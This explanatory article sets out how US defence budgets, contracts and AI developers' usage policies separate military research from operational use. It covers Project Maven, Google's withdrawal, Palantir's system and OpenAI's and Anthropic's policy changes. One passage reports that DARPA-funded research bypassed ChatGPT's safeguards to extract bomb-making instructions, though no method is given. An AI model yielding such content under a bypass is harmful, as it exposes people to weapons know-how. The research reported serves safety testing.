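# Defence-funded research and operational military use: how AI developers' policies draw the line

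## What counts as research and what counts as operational use

Defence-funded research is research and development that a military or intelligence agency pays for. Operational use is the use of a system by armed forces or intelligence agencies in real missions, including planning, intelligence, targeting and combat. Building or testing a system is not operational use. Several AI companies, some governments and some public research funders have tried to permit the research while refusing or limiting the use, and have written the distinction into company policies, contracts, export rules and grant conditions.

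The distinction between research and operational use is easier to state than to apply to software. A new armour plate must be manufactured before any tank can carry it, whereas a speech recogniser trained in a laboratory may already be the exact file that an intelligence analyst will run.

Most public information about these arrangements comes from the United States, where budgets, many contracts and court filings are open to inspection. The vocabulary therefore comes largely from US budget and contract law.

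### Eight kinds of research money

Congress funds military research through a budget category called research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E). The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, accounted for half of all federal research and development spending in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The department divides its RDT&E money into eight "budget activities", numbered 6.1 to 6.8, by the kind of work it supports. *Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation Appropriations* (2022), a chapter of the department's financial management regulation, defines them. The table below paraphrases the definitions and lists the discretionary amounts from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), part of the budget request for fiscal year 2027.

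| Activity | Name | What it pays for | Request, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Study of fundamentals with no specific product in mind | 2.1 |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Finding ways to meet a recognised military need, short of developing a system | 6.1 |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and prototypes for field experiments or simulated tests | 16.9 |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Trials of prototype systems in a realistic operating environment | 43.5 |
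| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering before full-rate production, including initial operational tests | 47.1 |
| 6.6 | Management support | Test ranges, laboratory upkeep, studies | 13.6 |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems already in service or approved for full-rate production | 87.1 |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programmes | Developing, buying, running and updating software | 1.9 |

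The list appears to follow the path from the laboratory to the field, and for a missile it roughly does. Officials call 6.1 to 6.3 "science and technology". An academic would most readily recognise this part as research, and it makes up about $25 billion of the $218.8 billion request. Under the department's definition, even 6.3 projects should aim to move from science and technology into the acquisition system, though not every project will. Work in 6.4 is supposed to speed technology "from the laboratory to operational use".

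Defining research by its funding is difficult because by far the largest activity, 6.7, pays for improving things that troops already use. The Congressional Research Service calculated that 6.7 took 37% of the main RDT&E title in fiscal year 2025, against 13% for science and technology. Its share is about 40% in the 2027 request. The department's programme codes partly reflect the difference between 6.7 and the other activities. Codes in 6.1 to 6.6 begin with 06, for the department's research and development programme, while a code in 6.7 begins with the number of the programme that the fielded system belongs to, such as 01 for strategic forces.

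Defence procurement rules do not make that distinction. Section 235.001 defines "research and development" as all the efforts that the budget activities describe. A contract to improve the targeting software on aircraft currently flying missions is therefore a research and development contract. A company that promised to accept only defence research, and used this definition, could take the contract without breaking that promise.

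Activity 6.8 causes a different problem by removing the boundary altogether. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended that software have a single budget item "with no separation between RDT&E, production, and sustainment", according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *New DoD RDT&E Appropriation Budget Activity*. The department put 6.8 into its budget request for fiscal year 2021. A programme in this activity can use one pot of money to write software, buy it off the shelf, deploy it and keep it running. Nobody could tell from the account alone whether a given month's spending went to programmers or to analysts in the middle of an operation. The largest item on the department's first list of pilots, at $250 million, was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, the office behind the AI programme Project Maven.

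Activity 6.8 makes up under 1% of the 2027 request, so the research budget as a whole does not work this way. Software funding may be moving in that direction, though. In May 2026 a subcommittee proposed, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, that any of the department's main appropriations should be able to pay for software throughout its life. Under that rule, the type of appropriation would not indicate what stage a piece of software had reached.

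### Grants, prototype agreements and ordinary purchases

The budget activity identifies the account. A separate choice, the legal instrument, fixes what the two sides owe each other.

A grant supports work that serves a public purpose and leaves the recipient largely in charge of it. A research agreement is a looser alternative. Under the U.S. Code's *Research projects* (10 U.S.C. 4021), the department may carry out basic, applied and advanced research through transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants", so officials call these deals "other transactions". Where practicable, the government should contribute no more than the other parties. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, summarises the department's guidance, which presents research agreements as a way to encourage dual-use work, meaning work with both civil and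 military applications.

A prototype agreement is the second type of other transaction, and it matters more for AI because the department has used it to bring commercial models into government. Its legal basis is the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* (10 U.S.C. 4022). The statutory meaning of "prototype" is much wider than the everyday one and includes a pilot or novel application of commercial technology for defence purposes, as well as a demonstration of operational utility. A chatbot that millions of people already use can therefore become the subject of a prototype project when a military command first tries it. The project may also aim to improve equipment "in use by the armed forces", so the definition does not rule out using a prototype in the field.

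The department can give participants in a prototype project a follow-on production award without a new competition if it chose them competitively and they completed the project successfully. The department itself decides whether they succeeded. The law defines that award as one that produces, sustains or otherwise implements the results for "continued or expanded use", and "continued" implies that people may already have been using the prototype. The statute imposes some checks, including written justifications for prototype projects above $100 million and advance notice to Congress above $500 million, but these depend on price and not on whether troops are using the prototype in real operations.

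The government uses ordinary procurement contracts to buy goods or services for its own use. These contracts fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a large body of standard rules and clauses. Other transactions, which include prototype agreements, are exempt from that regulation, and the parties can start from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". A vendor that wants unusual terms on how the customer may use its product therefore has more room to ask for them in a prototype agreement, though the customer is equally free to refuse. The type of agreement is still a poor guide to how the product is used, because an ordinary contract can pay for research and a prototype agreement can cover software in operational use.

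### Principles, policies and contracts

AI companies also write rules of their own, in three kinds of document that people often confuse.

*AI principles* are a company's public statement of what it will and will not build. They do not bind customers. They bind staff only as far as managers enforce them, and the same managers can rewrite them.

A *usage policy* sets out what customers may do with an AI developer's models. It binds customers who accept the developer's terms, and the developer can usually amend it without asking them. Some usage policies contain a research carve-out, which explicitly or implicitly permits defence-funded research under rules that otherwise restrict military work.

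A *negotiated contract* binds the parties that signed it, including the company, and normally neither side can change it alone. The parties can agree that the contract prevails where it conflicts with the standard usage policy.

If a company's principles rule out weapons and a customer builds one with the company's model, the customer has not broken the principles, because it never agreed to them, but it may have broken the usage policy. A defence ministry whose contract permits any lawful use may have broken no rules by doing the same.

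A developer's limits on use may also not bind soldiers when an integrator, a contractor such as Palantir, builds the developer's model into a military system. The soldiers have no agreement with the developer, whose contract is with the integrator, so the limits bind them only if the integrator's own contract with the military includes those limits.

### Four tests and one translation model

All of these documents need some way to tell research from use, whether or not their drafters spell it out. Four candidates cover most of the ground: who pays, what stage the work has reached, what the system does, and who uses it on whose authority. (Export control law adds another, which turns on whether the researchers intend to publish.)

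An invented example helps show the difference between research and operational use. A university group wins a Defense Department basic research (6.1) grant and builds a model that turns speech in little-studied languages into English text. Members of the group found a company, which signs a prototype agreement with the army. A unit tries the model on radio traffic between role-players in an exercise and likes it. Months later, a signals intelligence team starts using it on intercepted phone calls to help decide which callers to keep following.

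If the test is who pays, the grant counts as research money, and so does the 6.4 money that would normally cover the exercise. The intercepted calls are harder to classify because the answer depends on which budget the money comes from. If the team is adding the model to an interception system already in service, 6.7 money can pay for the upgrade. If the system belongs to a software pilot programme, 6.8 money can pay for both the upgrade and the daily running. The test clearly marks the end of research only if the money comes from the operation and maintenance budget, which covers routine running costs. The test also fails in the opposite direction. If the company had trained the model entirely with private investment, there would be no defence research to regulate, but the model would still be used on real intercepted calls.

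One test is what stage the work has reached. This works well for hardware, where a production line separates the trial version from the issued one. Here the grant work is early research and the exercise is a prototype trial. The intercept work looks like operational use, but the prototype agreement may still be running, and the department may describe the team's work as a demonstration of operational utility, which the statute would allow. GAO also describes an acquisition route called rapid prototyping, whose end product a military service can field as an interim solution. So users can already have a system that the programme office still classes as a prototype.

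One test is what the system does. The model turns speech into text at all three points in the story, so this test must give the same answer each time. Under a "no weapons" rule, the model passes throughout, even when it transcribes intercepted calls. Under a "no surveillance tools" rule, a strict reader could say that it failed back in the university, because it could already transcribe strangers' conversations. The department's definition of basic research even names surveillance among the military functions that such research may improve. The test works much better for purpose-built systems such as missile seekers, whose function is clear whoever holds them. It is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which are what the AI companies sell.

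One test is who uses the model and on whose authority. University researchers ran it under the terms of a grant. Soldiers ran it under exercise orders, with nobody's actual calls at stake. Intelligence analysts then ran it on real people's conversations to support a real mission, under whatever legal power allowed the interception. This test separates the exercise from the intercepts, which is where most people would say something important happened, and it agrees with the definition of operational use. It is the most accurate of the four tests but also the hardest for a developer to apply. A developer knows which agreement it signed and usually which office is paying, but it may have no idea what an analyst typed or uploaded on a particular night.

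The disagreement is sharper if the army unit decides that role-players are too easy and holds its trial on live intercepts from a current operation. The agreement, the 6.4 funding and the model are all unchanged. The trial is still development if classified by payment or stage, but it is operational use if classified by user and authority. A mistranslated call could send a patrol to the wrong house, even though the trial is still a prototype test on paper.

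## Project Maven, from pilot to permanent military system

The US Defense Department launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply commercial AI to drone video. By December, analysts were using the software on real missions while developers were still building it. Google was one of the companies involved, and when its staff found out, the company described the work as a limited pilot. The dispute that followed was the first public test of whether a large AI developer could help the military build a system while staying out of its operations.

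### From memo to war zone

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up the project in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), and put the under secretary for intelligence in charge. The new team's first task was to "field technology" that would automate part of the analysis of drone video "in support of the Defeat-ISIS campaign", the war against the Islamic State. The memo has no separate research phase. Working in 90-day sprints, the team would develop, buy or adapt algorithms and build them into programs of record, which have their own continuing line in the defence budget.

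The Defense Department had more video than its analysts could watch. Allen (2017), then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described analysts counting cars and people on screens and typing the totals into spreadsheets. A team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone recorded.

Maven's software was designed to count objects in drone video. Workers labelled objects by hand in more than 150,000 images, which developers used to train neural networks to recognise the same kinds of object in new footage. The software then ran on drone video and alerted an analyst when it detected something. The first version covered 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that one analyst would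 eventually do two or three times as much work. He said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", but in the same talk he linked the software more closely to weapons, saying that people and computers would together "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

Accounts of the first deployment differ. Allen wrote in December 2017 that the team had just given its first algorithms to analysts supporting real drone missions against the Islamic State, and that these users praised them highly. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, gives a less favourable account based on the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. The team deployed its algorithms in Somalia, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. The software later proved helpful at times, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in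 bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. The later account probably deserves more weight because Manson interviewed hundreds of people and had years of hindsight, though the two accounts may partly concern different sites.

According to Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Cukor pushed the military to use barely tested systems in active wars because he thought they would not improve otherwise. Soldiers were carrying out raids with Maven while it was still an immature prototype, so its stage of development is almost no guide to whether it was in operational use.

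### Google's account, claim by claim

Google signed its Maven contract in September 2017, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The company had been wary of defence work. It had withdrawn a robotics firm it owned from a Pentagon competition and cut some defence contracts at a satellite start-up it had bought, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test*. But its cloud business was trying to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft in sales to the government.

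Conger and Cameron made the deal public in March 2018 in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, on the technology site Gizmodo. A Google spokesperson told them that the project was a pilot providing open-source TensorFlow tools for recognising objects in unclassified data, and that the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

Outsiders cannot check this against the contract. According to The Intercept (2019), the Pentagon withheld all 5,000 pages of documents about Google's role, saying they contained critical infrastructure security information. Outsiders have to rely on leaked emails, a leaked work timeline, interviews and the Pentagon's own publicity.

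Maven's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, also called the project a pilot, which was fair, but Google's sales staff expected it to become much bigger. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), the sales executive Aileen Black put the total deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million for Google over 18 months. She expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's future revenue, but Black's wording fits the budget of the whole programme at least as well, and the department later requested $250 million for Maven in fiscal year 2021. Black also connected the deal to the Pentagon's planned move to cloud computing, under a contract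 worth up to $10 billion.

The claim about TensorFlow left out the most. TensorFlow is a free software library for building and training machine-learning models. Cebul noted in a report for a defence news site that its users already included Snapchat, Twitter and a branch of Airbus. If Google had supplied nothing else, the Pentagon would have gained little that it could not have downloaded. But the library cannot detect vehicles until someone uses it to train a model. *Google's expansion into security* (van Hardeveld, 2025) distinguishes the platform from the model, which makes the predictions in use.

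Google's own timeline, which The Intercept obtained, shows that the company did a good deal of work on the product itself. Shanahan met 50 members of the project team at a Google laboratory in October 2017, and the following week Google staff visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use the technology. Engineers worked continually with the military on the product, including its user interface, and considered how to handle harder tasks than detecting and classifying objects. According to Quartz, which was summarising emails obtained by Gizmodo, Google managers also pitched a "Google-earth-like" surveillance tool that would let a user click on a building and see everything associated with it. Google clearly did more than supply a public software library, although Van Hardeveld cautions that its exact role is still unclear.

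The claim about unclassified data is plausible. Before the project began, a colleague of Cukor's had paid a start-up $120,000 to train a demonstration model on unclassified drone video, so such footage was good enough for training. Conger and Cameron also pointed out that Google, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, had no cloud product for secret data at the time. But the classification of the training data doesn't limit where the military can run the finished model, so an analyst can use a detector trained on unclassified video to follow a truck in a classified operation.

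Google was also right that a person would review the flagged images, and the software made so many false detections that this review was badly needed. In April 2018, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, questioned how reassuring this was. From the public record, it understood that the software would flag people or objects for review, and that missile strikes on them would follow in some cases. Having a person make the decision does not turn a live drone mission into a test.

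"Non-offensive uses only" can describe either what the software does or what its users are trying to achieve. Greene's assurance to employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons accurately described the software, but not its users' aims. Pellerin wrote in *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*, a Pentagon article from October 2017, that the department collected the video to support counterinsurgency and counterterrorism operations. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported that Google's team was working to help analysts "better target bombing strikes" on the Islamic State. Manson concluded from her interviews that Cukor and his backers had intended from the start to use AI to target people and objects.

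By saying "only", Google also made a promise about other people's behaviour. It could not keep that promise after delivery unless the contract limited what the military did with the software, and the contract is secret.

The best defence of Google is the timing. Google's timeline had the Air Force analysts starting as "primary testers" in June 2018, three months after the spokesperson's statement, so its own contribution may still have been in development even though other Maven algorithms were already in the field. The department had also deliberately started with drone video. According to Allen, leading AI experts had advised it to choose a narrow problem where lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous, and counting cars seemed to qualify. Someone who judged the project in March 2018 by what Google's part of it could do might have called it non-offensive in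 good faith.

That defence soon stopped being true. The testers were the intended end users, and Google's algorithms went on to support Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, according to Kraus. Allen himself had warned that drone video can help determine whether somebody is taking a direct part in hostilities, and so may be lawfully attacked. Google's description was mostly accurate about what the software did at the time, but misleading about how much engineering the company was contributing and where the product was going.

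### The protest and the 2018 principles

Some 3,000 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by the time Global News published the text in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* in April 2018. The number later passed 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. The signatories acknowledged that Greene had ruled out "a narrow set of direct applications", but argued that the military could easily use the technology for those purposes once Google delivered it. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

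Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud business, had already raised concerns about publicity in a September 2017 email, warning colleagues that the media might accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons or technologies that enable them.

On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would let the contract expire in March 2019. She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to attendees who spoke to Gizmodo. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) summarised Gizmodo's report. Google did not cancel the project immediately, although the letter had asked it to, and did not concede that its description of the work had been wrong.

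Later that month Google published its AI principles. They consist of seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that the company "will not design or deploy":

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where Google judges that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
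- surveillance technology that breaks "internationally accepted norms"
- anything whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google said in the same document that it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The words "design or deploy" apply the ban to research as well as to use. Google drew the line by what a system is for, not by whether it is in service or whether the funding is a research grant or an operational contract. On paper, this avoids having to decide when a prototype has become a product, since a weapon is off limits even in the laboratory.

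It is unclear whether Google's principles would have barred Maven. The software's principal purpose was to find objects in video, and any injury depended on several later human decisions. A critic could argue that software which helps choose where bombs fall "directly" facilitates injury, but a company lawyer could disagree. The surveillance clause is also unclear, because it covers only surveillance that breaks international norms, and a government can argue that watching an enemy force from the air in wartime does not. The employees had asked for a ban on "warfare technology", which would have covered Maven under almost any reading. Google adopted a narrower rule and decided separately to end its work on Maven.

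Google also said it would consider the nature of its involvement, including whether it was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers or developing custom solutions. Its spokesperson had blurred this distinction in March by mentioning the TensorFlow library but not the custom engineering.

### Palantir and the Maven Smart System

Maven kept growing, reaching more than 60 sites during 2018, the year of the protest. Kraus describes its algorithms spreading from drone video to text, photographs, security cameras and footage from blimps. Cukor also wanted a single program that showed the detections alongside other data. Several organisations worked on prototypes from 2018, and Palantir's largely won and became the Maven Smart System.

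This was a different product from the detectors Google had worked on, and its use was close to targeting almost from the beginning. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing how it could help select targets. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest". According to Manson's account, as Kraus relates it, the Americans chose the name to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia directly. These packages often gave a possible target's slightly imprecise location, its elevation and the time of the sighting. The corps sent 267 of them on its busiest day.

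The contracts grew as the military used Maven more. In May 2024 the department awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, initially for five of its regional and functional commands, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Both figures are limits on what the department can order, not amounts it has spent.

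On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, directed that the Maven Smart System become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. He wrote that this would turn it from a "promising initiative" into a permanent capability with stable funding. Palantir had said in 2024 that a programme called Maven became a program of record in 2023, after moving to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery. A Pentagon official declined to say how the two changes differed, citing operations security.

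Feinberg also ordered the department's research and engineering office to take over authorising the system to operate from that agency. Maven began as an experiment under the intelligence office, and part of it moved to the research office when it was already in daily use in a war. The organisation chart, like the budget, is therefore a poor guide to where research stops.

A Reuters report, carried as Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, described Maven as the US military's primary AI operating system at a time when American forces had carried out thousands of strikes on Iran in three weeks. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets. The platform also used Claude, Anthropic's model. The reporting establishes that Maven supported the war against Iran, but not how many of the strikes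 began with one of its detections.

One official at the geospatial agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under a hundred a day to a thousand, and that adding large language models had raised it to 5,000. Human review becomes harder at that scale, because a commander cannot give 5,000 targets a day the attention that a hundred would get. One officer described approving the software's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during the early support for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system.

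It is unconfirmed whether the department completed the formal change by the September deadline, but adoption continued. The department's AI chief said the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" others (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). By late September it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), compared with the "tens of thousands" that Palantir had reported to Congress in 2024. Wider licensing for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the service opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). But Maven had spread for years without being a program of record. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that it probably would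 not have grown so fast with that status, which she sees mainly as a signal to the armed services to organise training and maintenance.

The department's request for fiscal year 2021 included Maven among the software pilots in activity 6.8, the account that does not separate development from use. Little is known about which research budget paid for Maven in other years because, according to Kraus, the department keeps the programme's budget secret.

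### What Google's withdrawal changed

The protest had more effect on Google than on Maven. It made the company wary of defence projects, according to Fortune (2026), and led to written limits that staff and outsiders could cite when challenging managers. The effect wore off, and Google dropped its commitments on weapons and surveillance in 2025. In 2026 it agreed to classified military use of its Gemini models despite an open letter from close to 600 employees.

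Project Maven was able to replace Google. Amazon already had some Maven-related work when Google signed its contract, and Kraus writes that Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place. One member of the Maven team still thinks that losing Google led to deaths. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, carried out without any help from Maven, killed ten civilians. He argued that they would have survived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Some delay is plausible, since Kraus calls the protest a major setback. But his argument also depends on the software recognising what the people watching that day did not, and nobody can test that.

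Maven continued to use Google's technology after the contract ended. Early in 2019, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that another technology company would take over the image-recognition work. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reported that this company would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. Walker wrote that the transition was consistent with the AI principles. His claim was defensible under Google's own distinction between general-purpose tools and custom solutions, but employees who had wanted Google out of the "business of war" were still working for a company whose servers supported Maven.

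Google's algorithms also stayed in use. When a developer lets a contract lapse, its future work ends, but the customer keeps the software it already has. According to Kraus, the Maven team had a different company maintain the algorithms after March 2019. That arrangement lasted until early 2020, when Apple bought the company and stopped its work on Maven.

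## How AI companies wrote and rewrote their military rules

Developers that sell access to large language models put most of their military rules in usage policies rather than in principles like Google's. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes the usual form as a list of forbidden kinds of content, which the developer can enforce by limiting a user's queries or banning the account. Such a list doesn't obviously account for a project's stage, such as research or operational use.

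OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all loosened their military rules since the start of 2024. OpenAI deleted a ban and later added an approval requirement. Anthropic kept its public bans and wrote exceptions into contracts. Google deleted its pledges. Meta kept its ban for everyone except the US government and its contractors.

### OpenAI and the cybersecurity contest

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies barred "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. It is unclear how strictly OpenAI applied the military ban. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and some custom chatbots on OpenAI's service suggested that American military personnel were already using ChatGPT for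 paperwork.

The rewritten policy still banned using the service "to harm yourself or others", and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer mentioned "military and warfare". The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes that revision as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service, and does not mention the military.

OpenAI's explanation changed over the following days. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember. He would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. He later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly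 bans the use of its technology*: it "was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the word "military". In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people thought it ruled out such projects.

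The project was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023) announced the contest in August 2023, with almost $20 million in prizes. It named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as companies lending expertise and models. OpenAI had been a public partner for five months when it changed the policy that it later said might have forbidden the partnership. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the company rewrote the rules so that its work with the Defense Department could go ahead.

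The old clause did not clearly forbid the contest. It gave military use as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, and repairing the open-source code that hospitals and power grids run on carries little such risk. The people using OpenAI's models would be competitors from universities and companies, not soldiers. But a military agency organised the contest, and a cautious lawyer could have objected on that ground alone. OpenAI could have settled the matter by adding one sentence permitting defence-funded cybersecurity research. Instead it removed the whole clause, which also made room for military work other than research, such as summarising intelligence or planning supply routes.

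Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept at the time that moving from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left space for OpenAI to support operational infrastructure, as long as the application did not involve developing weapons in a narrow sense. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, said the new text stressed flexibility and legal compliance over safety. A policy based on legality prevents very little of what armies do, because much of it is legal.

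OpenAI had a reasonable complaint about the word "military". Makanju told Bloomberg that the company had also held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. Counselling a veteran is neither research nor warfare, so a narrow research exception would not have covered it. A ban on military use depends on who the customer is, so it covers the army's hospitals and payroll offices as well as its artillery. The company could have resolved this by deleting "military" and keeping "warfare", but it deleted both.

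The contest largely matched OpenAI's description. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in the final, patched 43 of them, and discovered 18 real ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each gave $350,000 in model credits for the final round. DARPA said all seven systems would become open source under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Such licences cannot exclude a field of use, so a military cyber unit may run the tools as freely as a hospital, without any change to the research agreement or OpenAI's policy.

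Alvaro Velasquez, a DARPA program manager, said in October 2023 that work he had funded completely bypassed the safeguards of large language models and got ChatGPT to explain how to make a bomb. When The Washington Times asked whether DARPA had broken OpenAI's rules, the company replied with its general statement about clarity and national security. Velasquez's project was clearly research, of a kind that could make models safer, but OpenAI's current policy bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards, with no exemption for defence-funded researchers.

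### OpenAI's later revisions

By October 2024 OpenAI had a formal procedure for reviewing national security uses. OpenAI (2024) wrote that its product policy and national security teams assessed each proposed use against the company's policies and four values (democracy, safety, responsibility and accountability). The post's leading example was still the DARPA contest, but OpenAI also proposed new uses, including logistics, translation, summarising documents and studying civilian harm. An army can do all of these as research or during a campaign, and neither the post nor the four values distinguished between the two.

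A revision on 29 October 2025 put that review into the public rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", along with weapons "development, procurement, or use". This restored a check on military customers, but the check was now OpenAI's own judgement rather than the flat ban in the pre-2024 text. The wording is also awkward for defence-funded academics, because it does not specify whose purpose counts. A mathematician on an army basic research grant may think of the work as pure mathematics, while the army pays for it because of a military interest.

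In July 2026 OpenAI published its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, and on 20 November it folded them into the usage policies. The company will not support:

- mass domestic surveillance
- high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, without appropriate human judgement and accountability
- uses that evade legal obligations or oversight

Most of the detail concerns the use of force. Human judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must decide the conditions for deployment, including the type of target, the area and the time limit. Targeting is not banned outright, but systems that automate much of the process get closer scrutiny. Reviewers are to consider how close the system comes to the use of force and whether people can manage the system in practice.

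OpenAI also rejected the popular approach of drawing the line between offensive and defensive capabilities. It argued that a capability may be either, depending on purpose and context, so its principles rule out neither offensive operations nor intelligence work. This is true of software, and it undermines the kind of assurance Google gave about Maven in 2018. The principles also complete OpenAI's long move away from the 2023 ban. OpenAI first justified a change by pointing to a project that protected open-source code. Thirty months later, it had a written framework under which it could approve help with selecting targets.

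OpenAI's current policy still prohibits weapons "development, procurement, or use", "including conventional weapons". A section on "OpenAI-approved use" reconciles the two texts by allowing the company to grant particular partners case-by-case exceptions to some restrictions. These exceptions "may require written terms" and apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions. Law enforcement now needs approval as well, and so do intermediaries that give third parties direct access to the models. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them. Finding out whether a given army unit may use ChatGPT for a given task would therefore require the policy, the principles and the unit's contract, and only the first two are public in full.

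Caroline Zier, who previously worked at the Pentagon, now oversees OpenAI's limits on military AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic kept the prohibitions in its public usage policy but loosened some of them by contract. In June 2024, *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced "contractual exceptions" to the policy for government agencies that Anthropic had selected. The exceptions allowed legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence for purposes such as combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. Restrictions on designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in force.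 The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's scheme for grading how dangerous a model's abilities are.

Even this first, cautious step permitted operational use. An agency that uses the model to warn of a coming attack is using it in a real mission, and the announcement did not limit the customer to pilots or evaluation. From the start, Anthropic set its limits according to what the model was used for and which customer was using it.

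Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in December 2025, listed what the company weighed in its customer test: whether Anthropic's models suited the task, the agency's legal authority, its willingness to keep talking to the company, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. Most developers have published less about how they choose customers. The criteria are all matters of judgement, though, and an agency that met every one would still have no right to an exception.

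Axios' *Scoop* (2025), relying on one unnamed source, reported in October 2025 that Anthropic planned to go further by letting customers such as the Defense Department conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop, get recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analysis of it, and generate material for war games and military training. The company would also offer sandboxes, isolated environments where customers could explore possible future uses. Axios noted that Anthropic had previously restricted this practice.

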